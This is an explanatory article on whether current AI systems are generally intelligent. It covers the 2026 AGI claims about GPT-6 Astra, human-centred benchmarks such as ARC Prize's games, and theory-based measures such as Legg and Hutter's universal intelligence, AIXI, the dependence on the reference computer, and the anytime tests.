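# Are current AI systems generally intelligent? Human-centred benchmarks, broad game-playing competence and theory-based measures

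## What is in dispute when an AI system is called general

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with general intelligence, meaning competence, or the ability to acquire it, across a wide range of tasks. Computer scientists adopted the term in the early 2000s to distinguish this goal from programs that did one job, such as playing chess. They never agreed on how wide the range had to be or how to test for it. For years this hardly mattered outside the field, because no machine came close under any definition. By 2026, AI systems were writing software, proving theorems and operating desktop computers, and some of the people who build and supply them had begun to say that AGI had been achieved.

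### The declarations of September 2026

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" but left it to users to decide whether Astra itself met the definition. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there". Yet he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", and when asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring it, he answered that the term was a "mission concept or spiritual concept", though an earlier agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft had made AGI a contractual trigger. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) concludes that Brockman was treating AGI as a marketing term.

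Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). Huang had said much the same to the podcaster Lex Fridman in March, when he defined AGI as the ability to create a $1 billion company. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, points out that the September post didn't include this definition. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. He did, because Nvidia's chips trained Astra. The incentive doesn't make him wrong, but it is a good reason to rely on the evidence rather than his word.

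ARC Prize, a foundation that tests whether AI systems can work out unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, had some of the best evidence and drew a more cautious conclusion. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called Astra a "meaningful step change" on OpenAI's launch page, and the model had achieved a nearly full score on the foundation's current test. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* states "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The foundation had warned when it launched the test that a full score would not prove that a system is AGI. It also notes that the games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, which the real world mostly lacks.

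Part of the gap between OpenAI and ARC Prize comes from their definitions. OpenAI's charter, quoted in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026), describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". ARC Prize defines it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A machine could meet either definition and fail the other. A system that outperformed people in most occupations, but only after its makers had trained it on a vast record of each, would satisfy the charter but not ARC Prize's definition. The opposite would be true of a system that learned very quickly but had not yet been taught a trade.

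Brockman and Huang chose neither definition when they spoke. A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which runs the main research conference on the subject, complained that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) adds: "There is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI." Lacking such a test, the society compared Astra's results with the many tests that researchers have proposed since 1950. In Alan Turing's imitation game, a machine must pass for a person in conversation. The coffee test, often credited to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's house and make a pot of coffee. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, drew up ten tasks and proposed that success on eight would be strong evidence of generality.

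The society acknowledges gaps in its comparison. Its evidence on the imitation game comes from earlier GPT models, and nobody had tested Astra on some of the other abilities in the proposals. The society also warns against crediting one system with the work of another. A company's systems may together do nearly everything even if no single one does. Within days of the two declarations, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. The proof was still subject to independent scrutiny when the society wrote. According to OpenAI, a stronger internal model had generated the proof, and Astra had formalised and verified it.

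### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud, then a physicist writing about nanotechnology and war, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper. He meant systems that would rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, and that could take a person's place in industrial or military operations. Few people noticed the phrase then, but it caught on after Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested it around 2002 to Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher looking for a title for a book of essays. The book appeared in 2007, and an annual conference on artificial general intelligence began in 2008.

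The people who adopted the term "artificial general intelligence" felt that their field had become too narrow. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the term as a reaction to projects like Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov and could do nothing else. Goertzel recalls that in the 1990s, talk of "real thinking machines" got a researcher dismissed as a crank, according to Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, tells Scientific American that the label was "a pejorative" because it implied that anyone with a narrower aim was unserious. She adds that much of the narrow work on games later helped to advance the field.

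Since then the range of tasks covered by the term has narrowed, while the expected standard of performance has risen. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected machines that would read Shakespeare and also grease a car, and the coffee test likewise involves physical work. But robots kept struggling with doorknobs and laundry while software improved quickly, and Mitchell recounts how common definitions dropped physical tasks and came to mean what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* describes a further narrowing, to most of the "economically valuable" part of that computer work. As for the higher standard, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complains to Musser that many people who now say AGI mean a machine far beyond human ability, for which the older word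 is superintelligence.

### Breadth and level

The two drifts concern different quantities, breadth and level, and much of the argument over AGI comes from confusing them. Breadth is how many kinds of task a system can do, and level is how well it does them. Musser contrasts the pocket calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic and useless for anything else, with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but would attempt almost any request. Those early models were often wrong, and worse than a calculator at arithmetic, but they were broader.

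In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a grid that classifies AI systems as narrow or general and rates their performance as "No AI", "Emerging", "Competent", "Expert", "Virtuoso" or "Superhuman". They rated ChatGPT as general and "Emerging", meaning equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks. On this grid, a system can be general and still perform poorly, which settles many disputes. But the hardest question remains open because, as Scientific American notes, the proposal doesn't specify which tasks to use or how many of them separate a narrow system from a general one.

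Nor can breadth be measured without some decision about level. A chatbot that gives a bad answer to every question has wide competence only if bad answers count, so anyone who wants to count a system's tasks must first choose a pass mark. Astra's results, as the AGI Society lists them, show how much can hang on the choice: 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which consists of chores in ordinary desktop software. With a pass mark of 70% Astra can do both kinds of work, and with one of 90% it can do only the mathematics. (Seventy per cent of one test is not the same achievement as seventy per cent of another, which makes a single pass mark harder still to defend.)

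### How the systems learn and how people test them

Most of the systems in this dispute learned what they do, almost entirely through two methods of training. The older is reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts in an environment and a training procedure adjusts it to obtain more reward. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman traces his interest to Turing's 1950 paper, which proposed a "child machine" and a teacher who would give it rewards and punishments. In a modern version, the agent is usually a neural network, a large web of simple calculations whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. The network receives an observation, such as the picture on a game screen, and picks an action. If the reward that follows is higher than predicted, the procedure adjusts the weights to make similar choices more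 likely. The cycle then repeats, often many millions of times. The result is a policy, a trained rule the agent uses to choose its next action from what it has observed.

A language model instead learns to predict the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word) in an enormous body of writing, with a small correction to its weights after each batch of errors. To answer a question, the finished model predicts a word, adds it to the text and predicts again. This too is a policy, with the text so far as the observation and the next word as the action. A reasoning model is a language model trained further, largely by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. This training leads it to produce a long stretch of working before it answers. According to Franzen, OpenAI attributes Astra's abilities to combining the two methods, with large-scale training on data first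 and then reinforcement learning for longer and longer tasks.

Researchers compare such systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Many include a human baseline, the human result against which a machine's score is compared. A benchmark is human-centred if it has such a baseline or if its makers picked its tasks because people can do them. The comparison depends heavily on which people set the standard. ARC Prize tried its games on about 500 members of the public, whom it had not selected for skill at puzzles. Its baseline for each level was the median number of moves among those who finished it, which leaves out everyone who gave up. DeepMind's "Emerging" grade refers to an unskilled person, while a definition that Roytburg calls widely cited refers to a "well-educated adult". Roytburg presents the ten Marcus–Brundage tasks as a way to make that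 last standard concrete, but one of them is to write a screenplay of Oscar calibre, which very few well-educated adults could do.

The machine's side of the comparison also needs defining, because a model is tested inside a harness, the software that controls what it sees, remembers and can use. The harness can greatly affect the score. Astra's best score on ARC Prize's games was 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning from one step to the next. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. Anyone who calls Astra general should therefore say whether they mean the model alone or the model with its harness.

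### Three things that can be general

People apply "general" to a learning algorithm, to a single trained policy, and to the ability to learn an unfamiliar task. In everyday talk about humans these senses go together, since the same brain that cooks, drives and does accounts can also pick up a new card game in an evening, but a machine can be general in one sense without being general in the others.

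In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind applied one learning algorithm to 49 Atari 2600 games, without retuning it between games. The algorithm learned from the screen image and the score, and on more than half the games its results were comparable with those of a professional games tester. The algorithm was strikingly general, but the researchers trained a separate network from random weights for each game, which produced 49 narrow policies. The network trained on Breakout, for example, had no training in Space Invaders. This approach is usually called algorithm reuse, as opposed to a shared policy, in which one set of weights performs many tasks.

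The Atari agents were not general learners of unfamiliar tasks either. A defender could object that the training procedure learned 49 games without prior knowledge of them, but it needed roughly 38 days of continuous play per game, while the human tester had about two hours of practice. Engineers also had to set up a new training run for each game, and a finished agent could not be expected to cope with a new one. The agents were not built for transfer, which means success on a task that was not in training.

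A language model is the opposite in one respect, because it is a single policy shared across a very wide range of tasks. It uses one set of weights to translate, write code and explain tax law. It is much harder to establish whether it can also learn something unfamiliar, because its training data covered so much that few tasks are certainly new to it. Its weights also normally stay fixed once training ends. Stratechery's interviewer asked Brockman whether AGI would need a model that learns continuously, given that current agents get by on writing things down. Brockman replied that what matters is whether a system can learn from its user and adapt, and that it makes no difference whether the memory is in the weights or in a scratchpad. On that view the harness is part of the learner. ARC Prize is less ready to accept this, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve ARC Prize's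 games with only minimal software and its own notes.

### Four positions

Agüera y Arcas holds that AI systems have been general since the first large language models. He argues that predicting text requires so much knowledge of the world that one can ask such a model to do an open-ended range of tasks. He and the computer scientist Peter Norvig made this case in a 2023 essay.

Other researchers accept that the systems are broad but say they lack something people have. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness says they can't learn well without training on the entire internet. Goertzel uses Astra and finds that it does nothing he couldn't do more slowly himself, and he says the systems lack a creative spark.

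Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, denies that anything, including a person, has general intelligence, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun also regards human intelligence as specialised. Gopnik tells Scientific American that different problems call for different abilities and that these can conflict, as when the flexibility that makes young children fast learners also makes them poor long-term planners.

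Others think nobody can answer the question without a better measure. Arseny Moskvichev, of the Santa Fe Institute and the chipmaker AMD, told Science News that such a poorly defined goal cannot be reliably identified. Some who share this worry want a theory-based measure, whose tasks and weights follow from a formal definition of intelligence rather than from a human sample.

New test results bear on some of these views more than others. Bach's complaint can partly be tested, because researchers can measure how much text and computing power a model needs to reach a given skill, and a model that needed little enough of both would answer it. Goertzel's would be harder to settle until someone says what would count as a creative spark. No score could refute Gopnik, because she objects to the idea that a single ability lies behind all the scores. On her account, a machine that beat people at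 every known task might still be a large collection of special talents.

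## Mathematical definitions of intelligence that leave humans out

Shane Legg, who had earlier suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel, developed the best-known theory-based measure with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. For *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and other experts and looked for what the definitions had in common. They settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and defined each part of that phrase mathematically.

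Researchers had several reasons for defining intelligence without reference to humans. An IQ score ranks a person relative to other people. Scoring machines relative to one another would work badly, because some may outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the whole population changes as technology advances. IQ tests also rely on the assumption that the test-taker isn't just a set of tricks for answering IQ questions, which is safe to assume about a person but not about a program. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) mentions a small program from 2003 that scored relatively well on many IQ tests. Even a broad human test covers only the abilities that people consider important in humans.

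### The formula

Legg and Hutter use the reinforcement learning set-up, in which an agent acts in an environment to obtain reward. In one of their examples, a player guesses each round how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change the guess.

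An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward summed over every such environment, with simpler ones counting for more:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V(\pi,\mu)$$

Υ (upsilon) is the score and π is the agent's policy. Each μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a description of it on a chosen reference computer. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit, and Σ adds up the weighted rewards.

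Some environments have to count for more than others, because there are infinitely many and equal weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter based their weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They point out that ordinary IQ tests already rely on it. Almost everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers and then gives 58. An agent that has seen only part of its environment also has many explanations that fit, and favouring the simple ones helps on average only if simple environments carry more weight.

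Such a bet can go wrong. In another of their examples, a stranger lays out twenty ten-dollar notes, offers them one at a time, and shoots anyone who answers "Yes" to the thirteenth. After the first twelve offers, "Yes" is still the intelligent answer to the thirteenth, though someone not intelligent enough to see the pattern might survive by luck.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports using a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for weighting them. The objection has some force, because Occam's razor is a rule about what to believe, which doesn't automatically make it a good guide to what should count as breadth. The weights also fall very steeply as the program needed to describe an environment gets longer. An extra 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, makes an environment count for roughly 10³⁰ times less, so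 an agent could run a hospital superbly and get almost no direct credit for it.

The formula produces sensible rankings in easy cases. Deep Blue scores very low because chess has a small weight and the machine fails at nearly everything else. Legg and Hutter compare it with a simple learning program that keeps a table of which action followed which observation and how much reward came next. This program plays chess very badly but learns simple patterns in almost any environment, so it ranks above Deep Blue. A version that remembers two steps instead of one ranks higher still. Legg and Hutter didn't know where humans would rank, but suggested that the human brain, which is specialised for information from human senses, might not do especially well compared with some learning algorithms.

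### The perfect agent, and why nobody can build it

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had described some years earlier in the work that led to the formula. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as one it might be in, weighted as in the formula. Each new observation raises the probability of the environments that predicted it and lowers that of the others. Before each action, AIXI works through every possible future under every remaining environment and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. It needs no separate rule for exploring, because it tries something new whenever the information seems likely to increase its total reward. A specialised agent can still beat it in a single environment, but not on the weighted total.

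Neither AIXI nor the score is computable. To find an environment's complexity, someone would have to identify the shortest program that produces it, which requires knowing what all the shorter programs do. Some of those run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can distinguish them from programs that eventually stop. AIXI would need the complexities of infinitely many environments before its first move. Legg and Hutter add that even if it had them, calculating the expected rewards would be infeasible.

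They defend the formula by comparing it with the mathematical definition of a random sequence, which requires that the sequence contain no significant pattern. Nobody can check for every pattern, so statisticians check for many and accept that they may have missed one. If they had defined randomness as passing those checks, someone could have built a patterned sequence that passed. That is a good reason to keep a definition separate from its tests, but someone still has to make the tests, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that making one is "not straightforward".

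### A ranking that depends on the computer

The reference computer causes a deeper problem. The length of a program depends on the language in which someone writes it, and the formula doesn't specify one. Suppose that only three environments matter. Agent A succeeds fully in the first and fails in the others, while Agent B does the opposite. (Real programs would be much longer, but short ones make the sums easier.)

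| | Complexity and weight on computer 1 | Complexity and weight on computer 2 | Which agent succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 2 bits, 0.25 | 6 bits, 0.016 | A |
| Environment 2 | 5 bits, 0.031 | 2 bits, 0.25 | B |
| Environment 3 | 6 bits, 0.016 | 5 bits, 0.031 | B |

On computer 1, A scores 0.25 and B about 0.047, so A is over five times as intelligent. On computer 2, with both agents unchanged, A scores about 0.016 and B about 0.281, so B is eighteen times as intelligent.

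Mathematicians usually answer worries about the choice of reference computer with the invariance theorem. Any universal computer can run programs written for any other if it first loads an interpreter, so changing computers changes an object's complexity by at most the length of an interpreter, which is the same for every object. This hardly matters for long objects, since a few hundred bits make little difference to the complexity of a file with billions of bits. It also matters little for prediction over a long sequence, where changing computers adds at most a fixed number of errors. *Realism about the external world* (2026) explains that researchers in the field have therefore treated the choice as largely insignificant and concentrated on theorems that hold for any universal computer.

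For universal intelligence the guarantee is much weaker. In the example no complexity changes by more than 4 bits, so no weight, and therefore no score, can change by more than a factor of 2⁴, or 16. A's score falls by exactly that factor and B's rises sixfold. Both changes are within the theorem's bound, but they reverse the ranking. A would be certain to stay first only if its score were more than 256 times B's, because A's score could fall sixteenfold while B's rose sixteenfold. With an interpreter of 100 bits, A's score would have to be about 10⁶⁰ times B's. Most of the total weight belongs to short programs, for which a few bits matter most.

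*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows the same weakness in a more practical setting, where a predictor is trained on data weighted according to one reference computer and tested on data weighted according to another. A bound on the predictor's average error still holds, but the part of the bound that comes from imperfect training can grow by a factor of 4 to the power of the invariance constant. If the constant is only 10 bits, that factor is about a million.

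### How bad it can get

Legg and Hutter knew in 2007 that changing the reference computer could alter rankings, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines and simple reference computers. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Hutter and the computer scientist Jan Leike proved that an unlucky or malicious choice of reference computer can make the measure almost arbitrary.

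The easiest way to rig the score is to design an environment around the first action of an AIXI built for one reference computer. In this environment, that action leads to zero reward forever and any other leads to full reward forever. The environment gets 99.9% of the total weight, and the rest is spread over all computable environments in the usual way. Every environment still has some weight, so the weighting meets the definition of universal. But AIXI, which is supposed to be the perfect agent, now scores at most 0.001, while an agent that starts with any other action scores at least 0.999.

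Leike and Hutter also showed that what they call a dogmatic prior can corrupt AIXI itself. The prior can be built around any computable policy, such as doing nothing. It gives heavy weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after any deviation. AIXI therefore follows the policy unless it expects doing so to earn almost no reward. Since the environment looks normal for as long as AIXI conforms, no observation ever lowers the probability that deviating would end all reward. With a badly chosen dogmatic prior, AIXI can score close to the minimum on the original measure. The same construction can bring any computable policy, even doing nothing, arbitrarily close to the maximum on a measure chosen to suit it.

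The invariance theorem doesn't help here because acting differs from predicting. A predictor sees the next item in the sequence whatever it guessed, so its mistakes eventually correct a bad starting assumption. An agent sees only the results of its own actions, and a bad assumption can stop it from ever trying the action that would expose the mistake. Leike and Hutter give the example of an AIXI whose dogma is a policy that predicts only every third bit correctly, and which never learns that tossing a coin would do better.

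These are worst cases, and nobody would choose such a computer by accident. Leike and Hutter call for treating the computers in their proofs as unnatural. The result shows that the definition doesn't exclude such computers, so any confidence in the score depends on an extra assumption about which computers are natural. It doesn't show that two reasonable choices of computer would give a real system wildly different scores.

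### Attempts to repair the measure

Legg and Hutter suggested allowing only simple reference computers, with simplicity measured, for example, by the number of internal states and symbols. That would probably exclude a computer with an elaborate built-in punishment. But people would still have to agree on how to measure simplicity, and two small computers of different designs could easily differ by the 4 bits that reversed the ranking of A and B.

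Another idea is to accept a computer only if it and some standard computer can each run the other's programs through a short interpreter. Leike and Hutter object that someone would still have to choose the standard computer. Judging by their figures, the rule would probably also accept some bad computers. One such computer makes AIXI obey a dogma whenever obedience promises a reward above 0.001. It needs at most 10 extra bits to run the standard computer's programs. The interpreter in the other direction gets longer as the dogma gets more complex, so it should be short for a dogma as simple as doing nothing.

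In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Markus Müller tried to avoid choosing a reference computer at all. He imagined universal computers reading random bits. Occasionally the bits would form an interpreter for another computer, and the first would begin to behave like the second. Contrived computers are hard to emulate, so they should turn up rarely, and each computer's long-run share of the time could serve as its natural weight. However, no stable set of shares exists for the set of all computers. Müller could rescue part of the idea by restricting the set, but someone would still have to choose the restriction.

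A plain average over computers doesn't help either. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, mixed together the starting assumptions of all universal computers to model how an ideal predictor would learn from a dataset. Young proved that such mixtures give exactly the same class of starting assumptions as single computers do. Averaging requires deciding how much each computer counts, and that decision amounts to choosing one computer.

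Researchers have had more success in dealing with luck. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) allows negative rewards and proposes reference computers that give equal weight to each environment and its mirror image, in which rewards and punishments are swapped. An agent that ignores its rewards then scores zero, because whatever it gains by luck in one environment it loses in the other. This rules out measures on which doing nothing is nearly optimal. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) treats symmetry as one of the few candidates for an inherently desirable property in a reference computer, and compares the general problem of choosing one to asking which properties make a programming language good in itself. Symmetry does not determine how much weight chess should have relative to guessing coin flips.

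The 2021 paper also suggests that dependence on the computer may be useful, because there are many kinds of intelligence. Someone who wanted to measure chess intelligence could choose a computer on which chess-related environments have the shortest programs. This is reasonable, but it gives up the original aim, because Deep Blue could do very well on such a measure and the person who chose the computer would have decided what counts as breadth.

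Extensions of AIXI have not removed its dependence on the choice of universal machine. AIXI considers only computable environments and is not itself computable, so it cannot represent a world that contains another AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes agents that can reason about worlds that contain similar agents. But one of its lemmas constructs a universal machine that brings the agent's starting beliefs as close as desired to a chosen environment and a chosen policy. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) extends the agent to quantum information, which is a separate problem from deciding which environments should count.

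### Intelligence under limited resources

In 1995, the AI researcher Pei Wang defined intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment "with insufficient knowledge and resources". On this view, agents need intelligence because their knowledge and resources are limited. An agent with unlimited memory and time could consider everything, so it would not need to be clever.

Legg and Hutter quote the definition and call such resource limits "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if limits are an unavoidable part of reality, a definition need not include them. If they are avoidable, it would be odd to deny that an enormously powerful machine was intelligent just because it had more resources. They add that nobody would call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a person because its brain was smaller. An agent scores higher on the universal measure if it learns quickly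 from experience, but the amount of computing it needs to do so doesn't affect its score.

In *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), Michael Timothy Bennett of the Australian National University agrees with Wang and gives a further reason. He argues that software has no level of intelligence on its own. It runs on hardware, and the hardware acts in a world that includes the people who decide what counts as success. Changing the hardware or the world can make the same program succeed or fail. Bennett calls scoring software alone "computational dualism", after Descartes, who thought that mind and body met in the pineal gland. He thinks the reference computer plays the same role as the gland, and that Leike and Hutter's result is therefore to be expected.

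Bennett proposes comparing whole systems instead. One system is more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can and more, and the comparison accounts for how much experience and energy each system uses. Bennett defines an AGI as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. This approach avoids having to choose weights, but it leaves many systems unranked. In the example with three environments, each agent succeeds somewhere the other fails, so neither is more adaptable. The same is true of most pairs of real systems, including a person and a pocket calculator.

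Bennett also challenges the preference for simplicity, and would instead choose the hypothesis that fits the evidence while ruling out the least, which may not be the shortest. In experiments with binary arithmetic, this rule improved the rate of generalisation by 110% to 500% compared with choosing the simplest hypothesis. Because binary arithmetic is a small domain, the result is stronger evidence that the simplest hypothesis can be a poor choice than that Bennett's rule works everywhere.

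The definitions disagree most about extreme cases. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses perfectly by looking up every answer in an impossibly large table. Legg and Hutter say they don't care how a machine works inside, so they would call such a table intelligent if it scored well across enough environments. It wouldn't meet Wang's definition, because it never adapts and uses unlimited resources. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) gives a more recent definition closer to Wang's, which requires a system to acquire and compress useful structure with finite energy, time and memory, and explicitly excludes a large random table. The disagreement is even sharper over AIXI, which has the highest possible universal intelligence but isn't intelligent in Wang's sense because it can't exist with finite resources.

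A language model falls between these extremes. The universal measure counts only the rewards the model can obtain, not the data and energy used to train it. Bennett gives that data and energy heavy weight, because current learning methods need so much of both. In 2025 Bennett predicted that scaled-up models like GPT-4 would always struggle with novelty. Astra's nearly full score on unfamiliar puzzle games fits poorly with a broad version of that prediction, though Bennett had already distinguished reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 from pure scaling and called them hybrids.

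Resource limits also make these measures easier to compute. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) starts from Legg and Hutter's formula, replaces its infinite range of environments with a finite list of weighted tasks, and relates the total to energy use. That total is computable, but someone must first choose the tasks and their weights, as the makers of any benchmark do.

### Applying a definition to a real system

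By 2026 Legg and Hutter were themselves using universal intelligence more loosely. They co-wrote *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow AGI, which states that its use of the score "is not literal". The report uses the score to show that intelligence lies on a continuum and what would happen as the class of tasks grew wider. It places AGI on that continuum by comparison with people, defining it as a system that performs at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks.

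According to the report, anyone who applies the theory must also decide what to measure. AIXI is a learning algorithm, so its proper counterpart is a language model's design and training procedure, scored over everything the model learns in its lifetime. A finished model should be compared with an AIXI that has already seen the same training data. Scoring Astra without its training would measure the policy rather than the learner, which is the process that produced Astra.

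The theory suggests why current methods work as well as they do. Genewein and colleagues note that a model trained to predict a huge range of text can be regarded as a limited approximation of the ideal predictor inside AIXI. AIXI adds planning to this predictor, and today's agents also plan to some extent. They consider this some support, though neither complete nor conclusive, for the conjecture that the present approach could achieve a great deal. The argument concerns a training method and doesn't measure how general a particular model has become.

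Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, reject universal intelligence as a goal because no machine with finite resources could be strong across all computable tasks. This is a weaker objection to the formula as a scale, since a scale can be useful even if nothing reaches the top of it. Their complaint that a definition must also allow people to measure progress is harder to answer. Suppose everyone agreed on computer 1 from the example and tested the two agents in all three environments. The weights of all environments together can't exceed 1, but those three account for only about 0.3. Depending on how the agents did in the untested environments, A's true score could be anything from 0.25 to 0.95 and B's anything from 0.05 to 0.75, so the tests still wouldn't show which agent was more intelligent.

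There may be no correct definition of intelligence for theory to find. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) follows the philosopher Rudolf Carnap in asking only whether a definition is satisfactory for its purpose, using his criteria of similarity to ordinary usage, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. The paper compares six definitions and prefers one based on predicting the future and benefiting from the predictions. The universal intelligence measure is exceptionally exact once someone has chosen a reference computer. It then defines what it would mean for Astra to be more general than another system, but it gives no score at which a system becomes general and no way to learn how Astra would do in an environment without trying it there.

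## Tests built from those definitions and what they found

Nobody can compute the universal intelligence formula, so testers have to approximate it. They sample from the infinite set of environments, stop each trial after a set number of moves, and replace the formula's measure of complexity with one that a computer can calculate. The formula doesn't specify how to make these changes, and existing tests differ mainly in how they make them.

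The oldest of these tests, the C-test, came before the formula. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, and a colleague published it in 1998. It uses computer-generated letter series of known complexity. They made complexity computable by adding the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so that a search for the best program can skip very slow ones. The series a, d, g, j (next letter m) has complexity 9 on this measure. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x (next letter g) has complexity 12, because it alternates between a pattern that goes backwards through the alphabet and one that goes forwards in steps of two. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) reports that people's scores correlated strongly with their IQ results. But the small program that did well on IQ tests in 2003 suggested that a specialised program could also do well on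 the C-test. The C-test also required only prediction, so a subject never had to explore or plan.

### The anytime test

Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe wanted an interactive test that could score a person, an ape, a robot or an extraterrestrial, at any level of intelligence or speed. They called their design an anytime test because the tester can stop it at any moment and still have a score, which gets more reliable the longer the test runs.

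Hernández-Orallo and Dowe couldn't simply draw environments at random using the formula's weights. They estimated that the sixteen or so simplest environments would have about 95% of the weight, so a subject would meet the same few trivial ones repeatedly. Many environments would also be useless for comparing subjects, because the reward is the same whatever the subject does. Their test therefore uses only environments in which the subject's choices can always affect later rewards, and in which rewards range from −1 to 1 and average 0 for a subject acting at random.

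In one of their examples, a white ball and a black ball appear in two of three cells, and the subject presses one of three buttons. Pressing the button for the white ball's cell earns 1, the black ball's cell −1, and the empty cell 0. A subject that has worked out the rule averages 1, while one that always presses the first button averages 0.5, because the white ball is in the first cell half the time and the black ball never is.

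The test adjusts its difficulty and speed as it goes on. The first environment has a complexity of 1 and lasts one microsecond. After each environment, the software raises the complexity if the subject earned positive reward, lowers it if the reward was negative, and makes the next time slot half as long again. No environment appears twice, so memorised answers don't help. A program could still act at random until it got lucky and then do nothing to protect its score. To prevent this, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's scoring rule excludes more of a subject's latest rewards the longer it stays idle.

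The schedule puts slow subjects at a disadvantage. If the slots start at a microsecond and grow by half each time, they reach one second at about the 35th environment. A twenty-minute test contains only about 50 environments, so a person would have hardly any chance to act in 70% of them, and each would count as roughly zero in the final average. Extending the test to an hour would add just three more environments. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe allow longer starting slots for a familiar kind of subject, but setting the speed to suit people means the test no longer treats all subjects alike.

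They also acknowledge that complexity is only a rough guide to difficulty. An environment may have a long description because it contains something intricate that appears only after one exact sequence of moves. Almost no subject will ever make those moves, so the environment will seem easy to nearly everyone.

### Twenty people and Q-learning

In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave 20 students and staff from a university department a simplified version of the test, without the adjustable difficulty and speed. They also tested Q-learning on it, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps a table of how much reward to expect from each action in each situation.

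Each environment consisted of three to nine cells with random connections between them. Two characters, Good and Evil, moved between the cells in a repeating sequence. The subject gained reward by landing in Good's cell and lost it by landing in Evil's, but had to work out which character was which. Human subjects saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, because a symbol such as a skull and crossbones would have revealed which character was Evil. Each subject made 350 moves across seven environments, which the researchers expected to take a person about twenty minutes.

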